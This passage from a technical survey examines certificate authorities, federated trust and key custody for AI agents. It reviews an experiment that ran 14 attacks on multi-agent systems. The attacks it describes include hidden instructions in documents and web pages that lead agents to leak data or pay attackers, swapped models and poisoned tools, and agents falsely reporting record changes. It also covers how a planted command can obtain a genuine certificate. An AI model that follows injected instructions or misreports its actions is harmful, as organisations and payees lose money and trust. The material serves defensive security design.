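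The employee's request could also work as one of Hardy's capabilities, much like a signed mandate in AP2. It would permit a single payment of up to 5,000 euros to a named supplier for one licence. The payments agent would rely only on this permission, not on its general access to the bank account. Text from a web page does not carry this permission, even if many trusted agents repeat it.

The permission has to be specific, because if the employee left the supplier for the research agent to find, the attacker could still influence who got the money. Even with a strict permission, a hostile page could still lead the planning agent to pay the right supplier 4,900 euros for a licence that costs 3,000.

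MCP's latest revision, of 28 July 2026, makes it more important to send this information with every request. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, notes that the core of the protocol is now stateless, meaning a server need not remember earlier requests to handle the next one. Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, argues that the revision shifts the work of enforcing security from the protocol to the developers at each end. If those developers record origins differently, a request could lose the record of its origin when it passes from one company's agents to another's, where trust is lowest.

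## A federation of certificate authorities tested against attacks

A single CA certified all three agents in the purchasing example. If the company's planning agent also deals directly with the supplier's sales agent, each company will probably want to certify its own agents. The company's software must then accept certificates from the supplier's CA without letting that CA certify someone else's program as the company's planning agent.

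In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) designed a system for this problem and tested it against 14 attacks. Each agent gets a certificate from its own organisation's certificate authority, and the system adds several other layers of checks. With no checks, 43% of attack attempts failed, mostly because the language models refused. With every layer that can block a request switched on, 84% failed. The checks on keys and certificates account for a little under half of the increase.

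### Eight organisations without a common root

Nguyen and Husain, of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, simulated eight organisations that resemble universities. Each has its own CA and five agents, which handle admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and liaison. Every agent has a private database, and only the liaison agent can contact another organisation. The organisations use six frameworks for building agents. ATI's checks run outside the frameworks, so each framework needs only an adapter of under 40 lines.

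The eight CAs have no common root, meaning no authority above them that they all trust. Before two organisations work together, they exchange their CAs' public keys, an arrangement that engineers call a federation. SPIFFE, a project that sets standards for identifying programs, treats each relationship as one-way, so the company can accept the supplier's certificates without the supplier accepting the company's. Mutual authentication takes two relationships, so eight organisations that all accept each other need 8 × 7 = 56, and a hundred would need 9,900. With a common root, each organisation would install only one key.

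In return for the extra work, each organisation chooses its own partners and can drop one by deleting that partner's key from its machines. The key exchange also needs protection, because an attacker who replaced the supplier's key with their own could certify any program as one of the supplier's agents. According to SPIFFE, email generally offers no protection against tampering or a forged sender.

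### An identifier made from the key

An ATI certificate has six fields: the agent's identifier, its organisation, its role, the issuing CA, the validity period and the CA's signature. Nguyen and Husain left out details that other proposals include, such as the agent's capabilities, because no check in their test would use them. They say their checks use every field they kept, but none of the rules they describe uses the role.

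The agent does not choose its identifier. The software computes it from the agent's public key with a hash function called SHA-256:

agent identifier = SHA-256(public key)

It is infeasible to find a second key that gives the same 256-bit result, so an impostor could copy Chris's display name on Discord but could not generate a key that matches another agent's identifier.

The simulation keeps only 64 bits of the hash, which would be too few for real use. The certificate contains this short identifier instead of the key, so a second key with the same identifier would fit the same certificate, and an attacker with enough computers might find one. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment would use the whole hash. It would also need a procedure for replacing keys, which they left out. An agent that replaces its key gets a new identifier, so any rule that lists agents by identifier would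 no longer cover it.

### One request through the certificate checks

Suppose an agent at one university asks another university for a student's record. The agent signs the request with its private key and attaches its certificate. The receiving software checks the request's signature with the sender's public key, then makes six checks on the certificate.

1. **A recognised CA.** The issuer must be one of the CAs in the federation, whose keys the receiver already has on a list.
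2. **A valid signature.** The receiver verifies the CA's signature on the certificate, using the public key from its own list.
3. **A matching key.** The receiver hashes the public key that verified the request and compares the result with the identifier in the certificate. This check catches someone who has copied a genuine certificate and signed the request with a different key.
4. **The right to vouch.** The CA that issued the certificate must belong to the organisation that the certificate names.
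5. **The validity period.** The current time must fall between the certificate's start and end dates.
6. **Revocation.** The receiver must not have revoked the agent's identifier or cut off its whole organisation.

If any check fails, the software refuses the request before a language model sees it, so clever wording cannot help the sender.

Two more layers can still block a request that passes. Just before the model runs, attestation compares the receiving agent's model, search tool and standing instructions with approved versions. Policy then checks every database read or write by the agent. A fifth layer, accountability, records each allowed action in a signed log but blocks nothing. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, so an auditor can detect a change to an old entry but not the deletion of the latest ones.

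### The right to vouch for a name

The fourth check is easy to overlook because a certificate that fails it can be correct in every other way. Suppose the company's payments agent accepts certificates from both the company's CA and the supplier's. The supplier's CA, or someone who has broken into it, signs a certificate that gives a program the name of the company's planning agent. The CA is on the list, its signature is valid, the key matches, and the dates are current. When the program asks the payments agent for a transfer, the request seems to come from the planning agent.

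The fault lies in asking whether any trusted CA signed the certificate:

unsafe: accept if the signature verifies under the company's key or the supplier's key

safe: accept only if the signature verifies under the key of the organisation named in the certificate

The unsafe rule makes each organisation depend on the weakest CA in the federation. If each of eight CAs had an independent 2% chance of a break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. Under the unsafe rule, any one of them would let the intruder impersonate the company's agents. Under the safe rule, the intruder would have to break into the company's own CA, and the chance of that is 2%.

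SPIFFE's federation standard therefore forbids merging different organisations' keys into one list, and contrasts this with the web, where browsers check every certificate against a single store of roots. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard for identifying programs, makes the same rule mandatory. It also says a receiver must not look up the CA's key at an address given in the credential, since anyone can publish a key and point to it.

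Software can apply the rule by reading the claimed name before it verifies anything. *SPIFFE Certificate Validator (proto)* describes this method for Envoy, a program that relays traffic between services. Envoy reads the organisation's name in the certificate and tries only the key of that organisation's CA. If a different organisation's CA signed the certificate, the signature check fails. This order is safer than ATI's, in which a developer could leave out the fourth check and still have a system that accepted every genuine certificate. According to the documentation, Envoy's implementation has had little use in production and is only for connections where both sides are trusted.

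The rule is still needed under a common root. If a root certified both companies' CAs, a chain from either would end at the same trusted key, and each CA could certify agents in the other company's name. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, addresses this with name constraints. The root writes the range of names a CA may certify into that CA's certificate, and every later certificate in the chain must stay within that range.

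A name constraint on a CA works only if the software verifying its certificates enforces it. Tweedale (2019) points out in *X.509 Name Constraints and FreeIPA* that a CA restricted to a small company's domain can still issue a certificate for Google's, and software that ignores the constraint will accept it.

The constraint also has to match the kind of name agents use. Under Cooper's standard, a restriction on one form of name does not affect names in another form. SPIFFE identifies programs by URIs, which look like web addresses, so a constraint on website names alone would leave those URIs unrestricted. Even a constraint on URIs covers only the part that identifies the host. It could stop the supplier's CA from issuing certificates for the company's agents. But if the words "payments" and "research" come after the host, it could not stop a CA inside the company from certifying a "payments"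 agent when it should certify only "research".

ATI has no root to write constraints into certificates, so the receiver keeps a list of which CA belongs to which organisation. Nguyen and Husain call this a name constraint too, and it does the same job. If an intruder breaks into a CA, the list limits the damage to that CA's own organisation, where the intruder can still create any number of false agents.

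### The fourteen attacks

Nguyen and Husain ran each attack in five wordings on five models, three times each, for 75 attempts per attack. They began with no checks and added one layer at a time. The key column adds the signature check on the request, and the certificate column adds the six checks above. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed.

| Attack | No checks | + key | + certificate | + attestation | + policy |
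|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key asks for a student's grades | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone tells an agent to leak another office's data | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Employee requests every financial-aid record | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| Impostor has a certificate from an unknown CA | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone resubmits an approval already processed | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
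| Advising notes contain a hidden instruction | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Someone secretly replaces an agent's model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Someone replaces the search tool with a poisoned one | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Compromised partner sends hostile content | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
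| Agent presents an expired certificate | 54 | – | 100 | – | – |
| CA vouches for another organisation's agent | 75 | – | 100 | – | – |
| Someone replaces an agent's standing instructions | 27 | – | – | 100 | – |

Nguyen and Husain ran the last three attacks in only two configurations, one without checks and one with the layer meant to stop the attack. They inferred the other results from the code and included them in the overall figures of 43% and 84%. Across the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the average rose from 40% without checks to 57% with the key and certificate checks, and to 80% with attestation and policy as well.

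The checks barely slowed the agents down. On a laptop, all the checks for a request that used one tool took about 174 microseconds, including 151 for the key and certificate. A model takes a second or more to answer, so this adds around 0.02% to the wait. The timing excludes network delays and fetching updates on revoked certificates. ATI did not reduce the agents' success on harmless tasks either. They completed 83 of 90 with all the layers on and 82 without them.

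### Forged and stolen certificates

The attack that Nguyen and Husain call a stolen certificate is really a forgery. The impostor has a working key and a certificate for it from a CA outside the federation. The impostor passes the key check, which only tests whether the sender holds the private key, so adding that check hardly changed the result (53% to 56%). When the software also checked the CA, every attempt failed.

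A thief who has copied a genuine certificate but not its private key should fail the third check, much as in TLS. Nguyen and Husain did not test this, because their simulation creates and checks each signature in the same place.

No layer of ATI is designed to detect a thief who also has the private key, so the organisation has to discover the theft and revoke the certificate. How long the thief can carry on then depends on how quickly receivers learn of the revocation. Under Cooper's standard, CAs publish lists of revoked certificates at regular intervals, so a receiver may learn of a revocation an hour, a day or a week late. Campbell and colleagues recommend credentials that last only hours, which limits the damage even if nobody discovers the theft. In ATI, each organisation keeps its own revocation list, and Nguyen and Husain did not build a way to distribute updates.

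The only test of revocation involved a compromised partner whose shared content carried a hidden instruction. The certificate layer stopped 93% of these attempts because the simulation had already revoked the partner. Five attempts counted as failures, but in four of them no judge had returned a verdict. The test shows that ATI refuses a partner once someone has revoked it, but it did not measure how much harm a compromised partner could do before then.

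When no software checked certificates, a CA that vouched for another organisation's agent succeeded in 25% of attempts, and the models refused the other 75%. With the certificate layer on, every attempt failed. Nguyen and Husain attribute this to the name constraint, although they never ran the layer with only that check switched off. They are almost certainly right, because a certificate of this kind passes the other five checks.

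### Attacks by agents with valid certificates

Swapping an agent's model, poisoning its search tool and altering its instructions all succeeded against certificates, because these attacks changed what the agent was running but not its key. Without attestation, the model swap worked every time, since the new model was only asked to do its job and had nothing to refuse. Attestation stopped all three attacks. In a real deployment, however, the computer running the agent would report which model and instructions it is using, so an attacker who controlled that computer could report the approved ones.

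Another attack resembles the confused deputy. One university's agent tells another university's agent to mark a student as graduated in the receiving university's records. In a recorded run with GPT-4o-mini and no checks, the receiving agent saved the change. With ATI on, the request passed the key, certificate and attestation checks because nobody had faked anything. The policy layer then refused the change under a rule that lets organisations read each other's data but never write to it.

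The rule stopped only 71% of these attempts because it acts only when an agent calls the function that writes to a database. Some of the remaining 29% may not have changed any record, because the judges read only the transcript and could have counted an agent's false claim to have made the change as a successful attack. The rule against processing an approval twice had a similar gap, because it depends on the transaction's number, which some models left out.

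None of the layers was meant to stop the hidden instruction in the advising notes, and the average result across models stayed at 51 to 53% throughout. The agent that read the notes was genuine and ran its approved model, like the research agent that passed on the false deposit. Two of the models never resisted the instruction, while another resisted it 93% of the time.

An attack that combines private data from two offices can look exactly like an honest request, so Nguyen and Husain chose to let such requests through and flag them in the log for someone to review. They suggest that limiting which fields each office can return would help with the agent that leaks another office's data, but they leave that to future work.

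### An expiry date outside the signature

In the simulation, the CA's signature does not cover the certificate's expiry date. The software stores the date next to the signed data:

ATI simulation signs: (identifier, organisation, role, issuer), with the expiry date left outside

standard certificate signs: (name, public key, issuer, expiry date, …)

The holder of an expired certificate can therefore change the date to next year. The signature still verifies because the signed part hasn't changed, and the validity check passes because it uses the new date. If the company gave a contractor's agent a three-month certificate, the contractor could keep the agent working for as long as it liked after the contract ended, unless the company also revoked the certificate. A thief with an old key could do the same. The short lifetimes that Campbell and colleagues recommend would give no protection,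 because they only work if the thief cannot change the date.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge the flaw and say that signing the date would not change their results. They are right, because the attacker in their test presented an expired certificate without altering it. The 100% success rate against expired certificates therefore applies only to an attacker who does not change the date.

The flaw is simple to repair by putting the validity period inside the signed data, as Cooper's standard and the token format of Campbell and colleagues both do. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate software package that uses an earlier draft of that token format, so the package should not have the flaw. However, their results come from the simulation, and they do not report testing the package against the attacks.

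### How much the experiment shows

The agents in the experiment were real language models making real tool calls, but the organisations were simulated. All eight ran in a single program. The attack tests used only two of them, and most attacks took place inside one organisation. In ATI's design, an organisation that receives a request from another checks the sender's certificate. In the simulation, the software checked it once, where the request first entered the federation. When one organisation's liaison agent passed the request to another's, the software checked on entry only whether the partner had been revoked. The experiment therefore tested the logic of the certificate checks, but not two independent organisations applying them to each other.

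Nguyen and Husain chose the attacks themselves and matched many of them to ATI's checks, so the overall percentage is hard to interpret. The three attacks they added to the original 11 each had a check designed to stop it, and adding them raised the final figure from 80% to 84% without any change to the defence. Including more attacks that used hidden instructions would have lowered it. Nobody in the experiment studied the checks to find a way around them, as a determined attacker would.

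The measurements are also noisy. Some results moved by 10 to 25 percentage points when Nguyen and Husain added layers that had nothing to do with the attack. In the tests without checks and with only the key check, three of the five models sometimes returned empty replies, and some of these may have counted in the results. An empty reply leaks nothing, so it could make the undefended agents look safer than they were. Five models judged the outcomes, and four of them were also being tested, though the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

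The name constraint's improvement, from 75% to 100%, is no larger than the biggest of those chance movements. The improvement is believable because the code compares two names and refuses the request if they differ. A correct check will succeed every time, whichever model the agent uses, so the 100% figures confirm that the code works but provide little evidence about agents in particular.

The results are more informative about agents when the software did not check certificates. In those tests, the models let through 47% of the impostors with a certificate from an unknown CA and 46% of those with an expired one. The five models, which include GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, are old or small, and newer ones might refuse more often. But a model cannot verify a signature by reading a message, so even a better model would be guessing from the wording.

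ATI also works only between organisations that have already exchanged keys. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists as an open research problem how a server should judge claims about an agent from an organisation it has never dealt with. The company could use ATI with its regular supplier, but if its planning agent found a cheaper supplier online, someone at the company would have to obtain that supplier's CA key and confirm it was genuine before the two companies could use ATI.

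## Issuing certificates and guarding the keys

Two companies that have not exchanged their CAs' keys need an issuer that both already trust. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent two certificates, one from a private CA for use inside its own organisation and one that leads back to a public CA for use with outsiders.

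### Two certificates for each agent

Most of these researchers work at the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain. Their prototype shares the name ATI with Nguyen and Husain's system but has a different design.

The private CA can issue and cancel certificates quickly because nobody outside the organisation is involved. A public CA certifies an intermediate CA, which certifies the agents in its own domain. A company that trusts the public CA can check a new supplier's agent without first exchanging keys with the supplier.

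An agent gets its public identity from a registry, as follows.

1. The agent's software generates a key pair. It sends the registry the public key, the agent's existing identifier and a description that includes its version, address and capabilities.
2. The registry checks that the applicant controls the domain name it claims. The applicant has to publish a value in the domain's records in the DNS, the internet's directory of names, which only someone in control of the domain should be able to do.
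3. The registry adds its own ending to the existing identifier, so an agent from abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn.
4. The registry ties the new name to the public key and both certificates, records the registration in a log and publishes DNS records for the new name.

A central root keeps a list of approved registries, but no records of individual agents. If an intruder takes over a registry, the root can announce that nobody should trust that registry any more.

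The design has three levels of authentication. At the basic level, the agents check each other's certificates over mutual TLS. This stops an impostor who lacks the private key or has a certificate from an unknown CA, but not one who has a false certificate from a trusted CA.

### How one CA exposed Gmail users in Iran

The best-known case of a trusted CA issuing false certificates involved DigiNotar, a Dutch company. An intruder broke into its systems in June 2011 and issued at least 531 false certificates over the following weeks. One was valid for every site under google.com. Google had never been a DigiNotar customer, but browsers at the time accepted a certificate for any website from any CA on their list of trusted CAs.

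DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, without telling the public. It missed the one for Google, which someone used to intercept connections to Google. The security company Fox-IT later traced about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The interception came to light in late August when Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of Google's legitimate CAs, warned a user in Iran. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs, and the company went bankrupt in September.

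Revocation failed here because a CA can't revoke a certificate it doesn't know about. A rule limiting which names each CA may certify, like the one in the eight-organisation test, would have stopped the false Google certificate. But such a rule is hard to apply to a public CA, whose business is to certify any customer's domain.

### Logs that expose a false certificate

Google's engineers responded with certificate transparency, a system for recording certificates in public logs. Before a website uses a new certificate, the CA normally submits it to these logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates from public CAs that lack such promises. If an intruder at a CA issues a false certificate, Chrome will therefore reject it unless it has been submitted to the logs, where the website's real owner can find it.

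A log would be little use if its operator could quietly delete an entry, so it combines all its entries into a single hash. For four certificates a, b, c and d:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a, b), and anyone can recompute the root from those two values and c. Removing or changing a certificate changes the root. The proof stays short because each extra hash doubles the number of certificates the log can hold, so about 30 hashes are enough for a billion certificates. People who monitor the log compare roots in case the operator shows different versions to different visitors.

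The enhanced level applies this to agents. The receiver looks up the agent's registration in a log and compares the certificate's fingerprint (a hash of the certificate) with the one recorded there. This catches a false certificate that an intruder issued without logging it. If the intruder did log it, the receiver accepts it until someone at the supplier notices the entry. If the supplier registers thousands of agents a day, that could take a while unless software compares the log with the supplier's own records. Competitors could also use the log to see which agents the supplier runs.

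### A second opinion from the DNS

At the advanced level, the receiver also checks the agent's public key against the DNS. A standard called DANE lets the owner of a name publish the correct key's fingerprint there, and DNSSEC signs the record so that receivers can detect a forgery. A false certificate then fails even if an intruder has logged it, because its key does not match the published fingerprint.

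This helps only if different parties control the certificate and the DNS record. In this design, the registry handles the certificates, writes the log entry and publishes the DNS records for names under its own ending. An intruder who controlled the registry could make all three match. Looking up the fingerprint under abc.com, which the registry does not control, would be safer.

Zhang and colleagues did not attack the three levels. The table shows what should follow from the checks they describe.

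| What the attacker has | Basic | Enhanced | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from an unknown CA | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| False certificate from a trusted CA, not logged | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| False certificate from a trusted CA, logged | Accepted | Accepted until someone notices | Refused |
| Control of the registry | Accepted | Accepted until someone notices | Accepted until someone notices |
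| Copy of the agent's real private key | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

They timed only registration and lookup, not the levels. Registering an agent took 58 milliseconds on average and finding one took 25, though the slowest 1% of lookups took 165 or more. The prototype handled over 19,000 registrations or 29,000 lookups a second. Registration would probably be slower on the open internet, where a change to a DNS record can take minutes to reach every server. The figures show that a registry could serve many agents, but not how much time the extra checks would add.

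### Which program is asking

The domain check establishes that an applicant controls abc.com, but it can't distinguish abc.com's sales agent from any other program that abc.com runs. The organisation's private CA has to do that, and a new agent doesn't yet have a key to prove its identity. Giving the agent a password for its first request wouldn't solve the problem, because the password would also have to be delivered safely.

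SPIRE, an open-source program that issues certificates under the SPIFFE standards, relies on the machine and its operating system instead of a password.

1. An administrator registers a name, such as spiffe://company.example/research, and describes the program that may have it, for example by its user account or container image (the packaged copy of the software).
2. A SPIRE helper program runs on each machine. It proves to the central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for instance with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
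3. The research agent starts up and asks the helper for a certificate over a channel that exists only within that machine. It presents no secret.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is on the other end of the channel, then looks up that process's account, program file or container.
5. If these match the registered description, the helper gives the agent a private key and a certificate that the SPIRE server has signed. By default, the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it about halfway through.

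The process cannot falsify the account it runs under, because the operating system supplies that information. But the check reveals little about the agent's behaviour. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE establishes which machine or container is running, not which language model.

The check has another weakness with agents that can run commands. If text on a web page leads the research agent to start a program, that program runs under the same account and in the same container as the agent. It could then request a certificate from the helper and receive a genuine one, with the private key. An administrator can also require a particular program file, but many agents run on the same Python interpreter, so their program files are identical.

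The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends tying each agent's identity to signed claims about its current code and model, and checking those claims at every critical operation. This would catch a replaced model if the company using the agent runs the model itself. A company that rents a model over the internet cannot inspect it and has to trust what the provider says about it.

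### One name for thousands of runs

A company that appears to have one research agent may start a new copy of it for every question. *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026) describes thousands of such copies a day, each running for a few minutes and all authenticating with the same credential, which remains valid after they stop.

SPIRE gives the same name to every agent copy that matches the same description, and copies on the same machine can even receive the same key. The planning agent therefore needs only one authorization rule for "research", but investigators cannot tell from a signature which copy sent a false report. Revoking the certificate of one manipulated copy can also cut off honest copies that share it.

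The company could add a run number to the name:

spiffe://company.example/research/run-48213

The authorization rule would check only the part of the name up to "research", and the log would keep the whole name. The software that starts each copy would first have to register it with SPIRE under something unique to it, such as its own container label. Each copy would then get its own key, which the company could revoke separately.

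Practice is not yet settled. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked the public whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

### A key the agent cannot read

SPIRE gives the private key to the agent's own software, where an intruder or a planted command might copy it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for agents' identities, permissions and records, keeps the key where the agent can't reach it. Its performance tests have not yet been done.

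In InterSAGE, a separate component called the kernel generates the key pair and keeps the private key. The agent gets only a reference to the key, which it can use to request a signature. The key never enters the text that the language model reads, so no message can make the model reveal it. The key also can't end up in the agent's logs, as the CoralOS secret did.

Zou and colleagues offer three ways to store the key. For development, the kernel can use a file that only one user account may read. For production, they recommend the operating system's keychain, and for the highest security, an enclave, which is a protected area of the processor. They state that the key never leaves its protected boundary in any of the three, but this is doubtful for the file. If the agent has a terminal and runs under the same account as the kernel, it could copy the key with a single command. To prevent this,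 the kernel would need its own account.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* instead recommends storing agents' private keys, encrypted, in a central service that replaces them automatically. Such a service normally sends the key to the program that needs it, so a copy still reaches the agent's machine. Regular replacement limits how long a stolen copy works but doesn't prevent the theft.

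### Signatures on request

Keeping the key in a kernel does not stop a manipulated agent from using it. Suppose the planning agent has read the false report about a 4,000-euro deposit, and its software asks the kernel to sign a transfer request. The kernel signs because the planning agent is allowed to request transfers. The payments agent finds the signature valid and makes the payment, so the attacker gets the money without seeing the key.

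The formal definition of a secure signature leaves this case out. In the definition that Zou and colleagues rely on, the attacker may ask for signatures on any messages m₁, …, mₙ. The attacker wins only by producing a valid signature on a new message:

forgery = valid signature on m*, where m* is not one of m₁, …, mₙ

The agent asked the kernel to sign the deposit request, so the request is not a forgery. Even a perfectly secure signature scheme therefore does not stop the money from going to the attacker.

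Zou and colleagues accept this limit. They assume an attacker who can control the agent's own code through prompt injection but cannot extract the key. They exclude the misuse of permissions an agent really has, which they regard as a failure of the language model, not of the protocol. They also assume that the kernel never signs without authorization, but this doesn't help here because the planning agent is authorized.

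Keeping the key out of the agent's reach is still worthwhile. A thief with a copy of the key can sign from anywhere until the certificate expires or the company revokes it. An attacker who can only manipulate the agent must go through the agent to sign, so the company can end the misuse by stopping it. The kernel can also record each request and limit how many it signs per hour.

The attacker might collect signed requests to use after the company has stopped the agent, so the kernel itself would have to add the time and a number from the recipient to each request. To prevent the misuse altogether, the kernel would also have to check something the agent can't write, such as the employee's permission for that particular payment.

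### How long a stolen key stays useful

If a thief does copy the key, the damage depends partly on time. Let L be the certificate's lifetime and a its age at the theft. Let D be the time until someone discovers the theft and revokes the certificate, and R the time until the payments agent learns of the revocation. The thief can then use the key for:

useful time = min(L − a, D + R)

The table gives the longest useful time, for a key stolen just after the CA issued the certificate.

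| What happens after the theft | One-hour certificate | 90-day certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody revokes it | 1 hour | 90 days |
| Discovery after 3 days, news arrives in 10 minutes | 1 hour | 3 days and 10 minutes |
| Discovery after 3 days, news arrives in a week | 1 hour | 10 days |
| Discovery after 10 minutes, news arrives in 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

If a key is stolen at a random moment and its certificate is never revoked, the thief can use it for half the certificate's lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour certificate and 45 days for a 90-day one. The one-hour certificate is therefore far safer when nobody notices the theft, and revocation matters mainly for the 90-day one.

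A thief who requested 5,000 euros every minute would take 300,000 euros before a one-hour certificate expired, so the payments agent also needs a limit on the total. A short lifetime helps only if each renewal uses a new key, because the new certificate is not secret and the thief could use it with the old key. Even then, a thief who still has access to the machine can steal the next key.

AWS states that revocation can cut off an agent "within minutes". The payments agent can download a list of revoked certificates, or check a single certificate with the CA through a service called OCSP. Either method works only if the payments agent runs the check and refuses to pay when it gets no answer. Otherwise, a thief who blocks its connection to the CA could keep using a revoked certificate.

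Short lifetimes have drawbacks too. If each agent renews halfway through its certificate's lifetime, 1,000 agents with one-hour certificates need 48,000 new certificates a day, compared with about 22 for 90-day certificates. With one-hour certificates, a CA outage of more than half an hour would also start to cut agents off.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, argue that short-lived credentials are poorly suited to long-running agents. This objection is weak inside one company, where software such as SPIRE renews certificates without interrupting the agent. It is stronger for an agent that works for months among strangers and depends on an outside issuer for renewals. But Reid and colleagues also point out that revocations can't be announced reliably without a central provider in touch with everyone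 who might check a credential. Such an agent therefore can't easily do without short lifetimes either.

### Identifiers without a registrar

Some designers want to use decentralised identifiers (DIDs) to avoid depending on a CA. An agent creates its own DID from a public key and proves ownership by signing with the private key. The DID leads to a document that lists the agent's public keys and network addresses. Ramil and colleagues favour DIDs because developers can copy and retire agents within seconds, across platforms that do not trust each other and share no registrar.

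With a DID, an agent doesn't need to ask anyone for a name. The DID can show that the same key signed two messages, but like any public key without a certificate, it does not show who owns the key. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs at almost no cost.

To connect the DID to the supplier, the agent needs a verifiable credential, a signed statement from an issuer that the company trusts. The issuer has much the same role as a CA, and an intruder who broke into it could issue false credentials, as happened at DigiNotar. The company can spread the risk by choosing different issuers for different claims, but it has to decide which ones to trust.

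Agents also need somewhere to publish their DID documents and revoked credentials. Ramil and colleagues note that this is generally a blockchain, because its records are hard to alter. One common type of DID, did:web, instead keeps the document on the owner's website, so anyone checking it depends on the domain name and the website's ordinary certificate from a public CA. A DID that consists only of an encoded key needs no registry, but it changes when the key changes, like the identifiers in Nguyen and Husain's system.

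InterSAGE uses DIDs and still has a central authority. Its Global Agent Registry signs an identity card for each agent:

card = signature by the registry on (DID, public key, maximum permissions)

Before signing, the registry checks the developer, the code, the person operating the agent and the place where it will run. An attacker who stole only the operator's login still couldn't register different code under the developer's name. But these checks depend on the registry, and Zou and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen its root key. They allow several registries to share the role, but it would then again be necessary to decide which registry may vouch for which agent.

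### Who issues certificates to agents now

The tools for issuing certificates to agents within a single company already exist. AWS sells a private CA that can issue and renew agents' certificates, and it advises customers to use mutual TLS for all traffic between agents. Its guidance lists shared API keys and one-way TLS, in which only the server proves its identity, as common mistakes. The guidance is good evidence that companies can buy such a system, but it isn't evidence that many have bought one.

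In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* recommended building on existing standards, including SPIFFE, OAuth 2.0 (an authorization standard) and ordinary certificates, as a starting point that will need to evolve. It also reported that people commonly share their passwords with agents, and that companies deploy agents with long-lived keys because this is often the fastest way to get the agents working. Consumers' agents are harder to identify than a company's own, because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

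NIST's own project is still at an early stage. Booth (2026) followed in October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that standards are normally much more mature when his centre begins a project like this. He added that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, and that more wanted to adapt.

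Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from buying on its site, partly because Muse did not identify itself. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each web request, which any program can copy. An Infosecurity Magazine opinion article, *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, argues that companies fall back on terms of service because they have not adopted a common protocol for identifying each other's agents.

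Reid and colleagues found in August that agents have no widely trusted public issuer comparable to Let's Encrypt, the free, automated certificate authority that helped make encryption normal on the web. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no equivalent issuer. Reid and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of money and the lack of an organisation with the standing to bring everyone together. They suggest that a standards body could fill it with government funding.

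The registry Zhang and colleagues propose could become such an issuer, but it is only a prototype. Let's Encrypt can't simply extend its service to agents either. It announced in 2025 that it would stop issuing certificates for the client's end of a TLS connection, the end an agent uses when it sends a request.

This gap may be easier to close for companies. An automated issuer could confirm that the supplier controls its domain, as Let's Encrypt does for websites, and let the supplier certify its own agents under that domain. The company would then know which business it was dealing with, but not which program or model. People without their own domain would still need another way to prove who is responsible for their agents.

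## Certificates that state an agent's tools

Even a certificate that identified an agent's exact program would leave out its tools, which can change while the program stays the same. Suppose an employee adds a payment tool from a plugin marketplace to the research agent. The agent's name, key and certificate don't change, so its peers still trust it as an agent that can only look things up. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

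*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes putting an agent's tool list in its certificate to prevent "silent capability escalation", in which an agent gains tools without approval. If the list changes, the agent loses access until a person or organisation approves the new one. The paper also proposes a way to check which model an agent ran, and a signed record of what agents send each other. The certificate works well against careless changes, but an attacker who controls the agent's software may be able to report the old list.

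A language model receives tool descriptions and conversation as the same kind of text, but the software around it can treat them differently. An agent's tools determine which actions it can take, and the conversation influences which of those actions it chooses. Zhou's design therefore invalidates the certificate when the agent gains a new tool, but not when it receives a new message.

### The tree of issuers and the attacker

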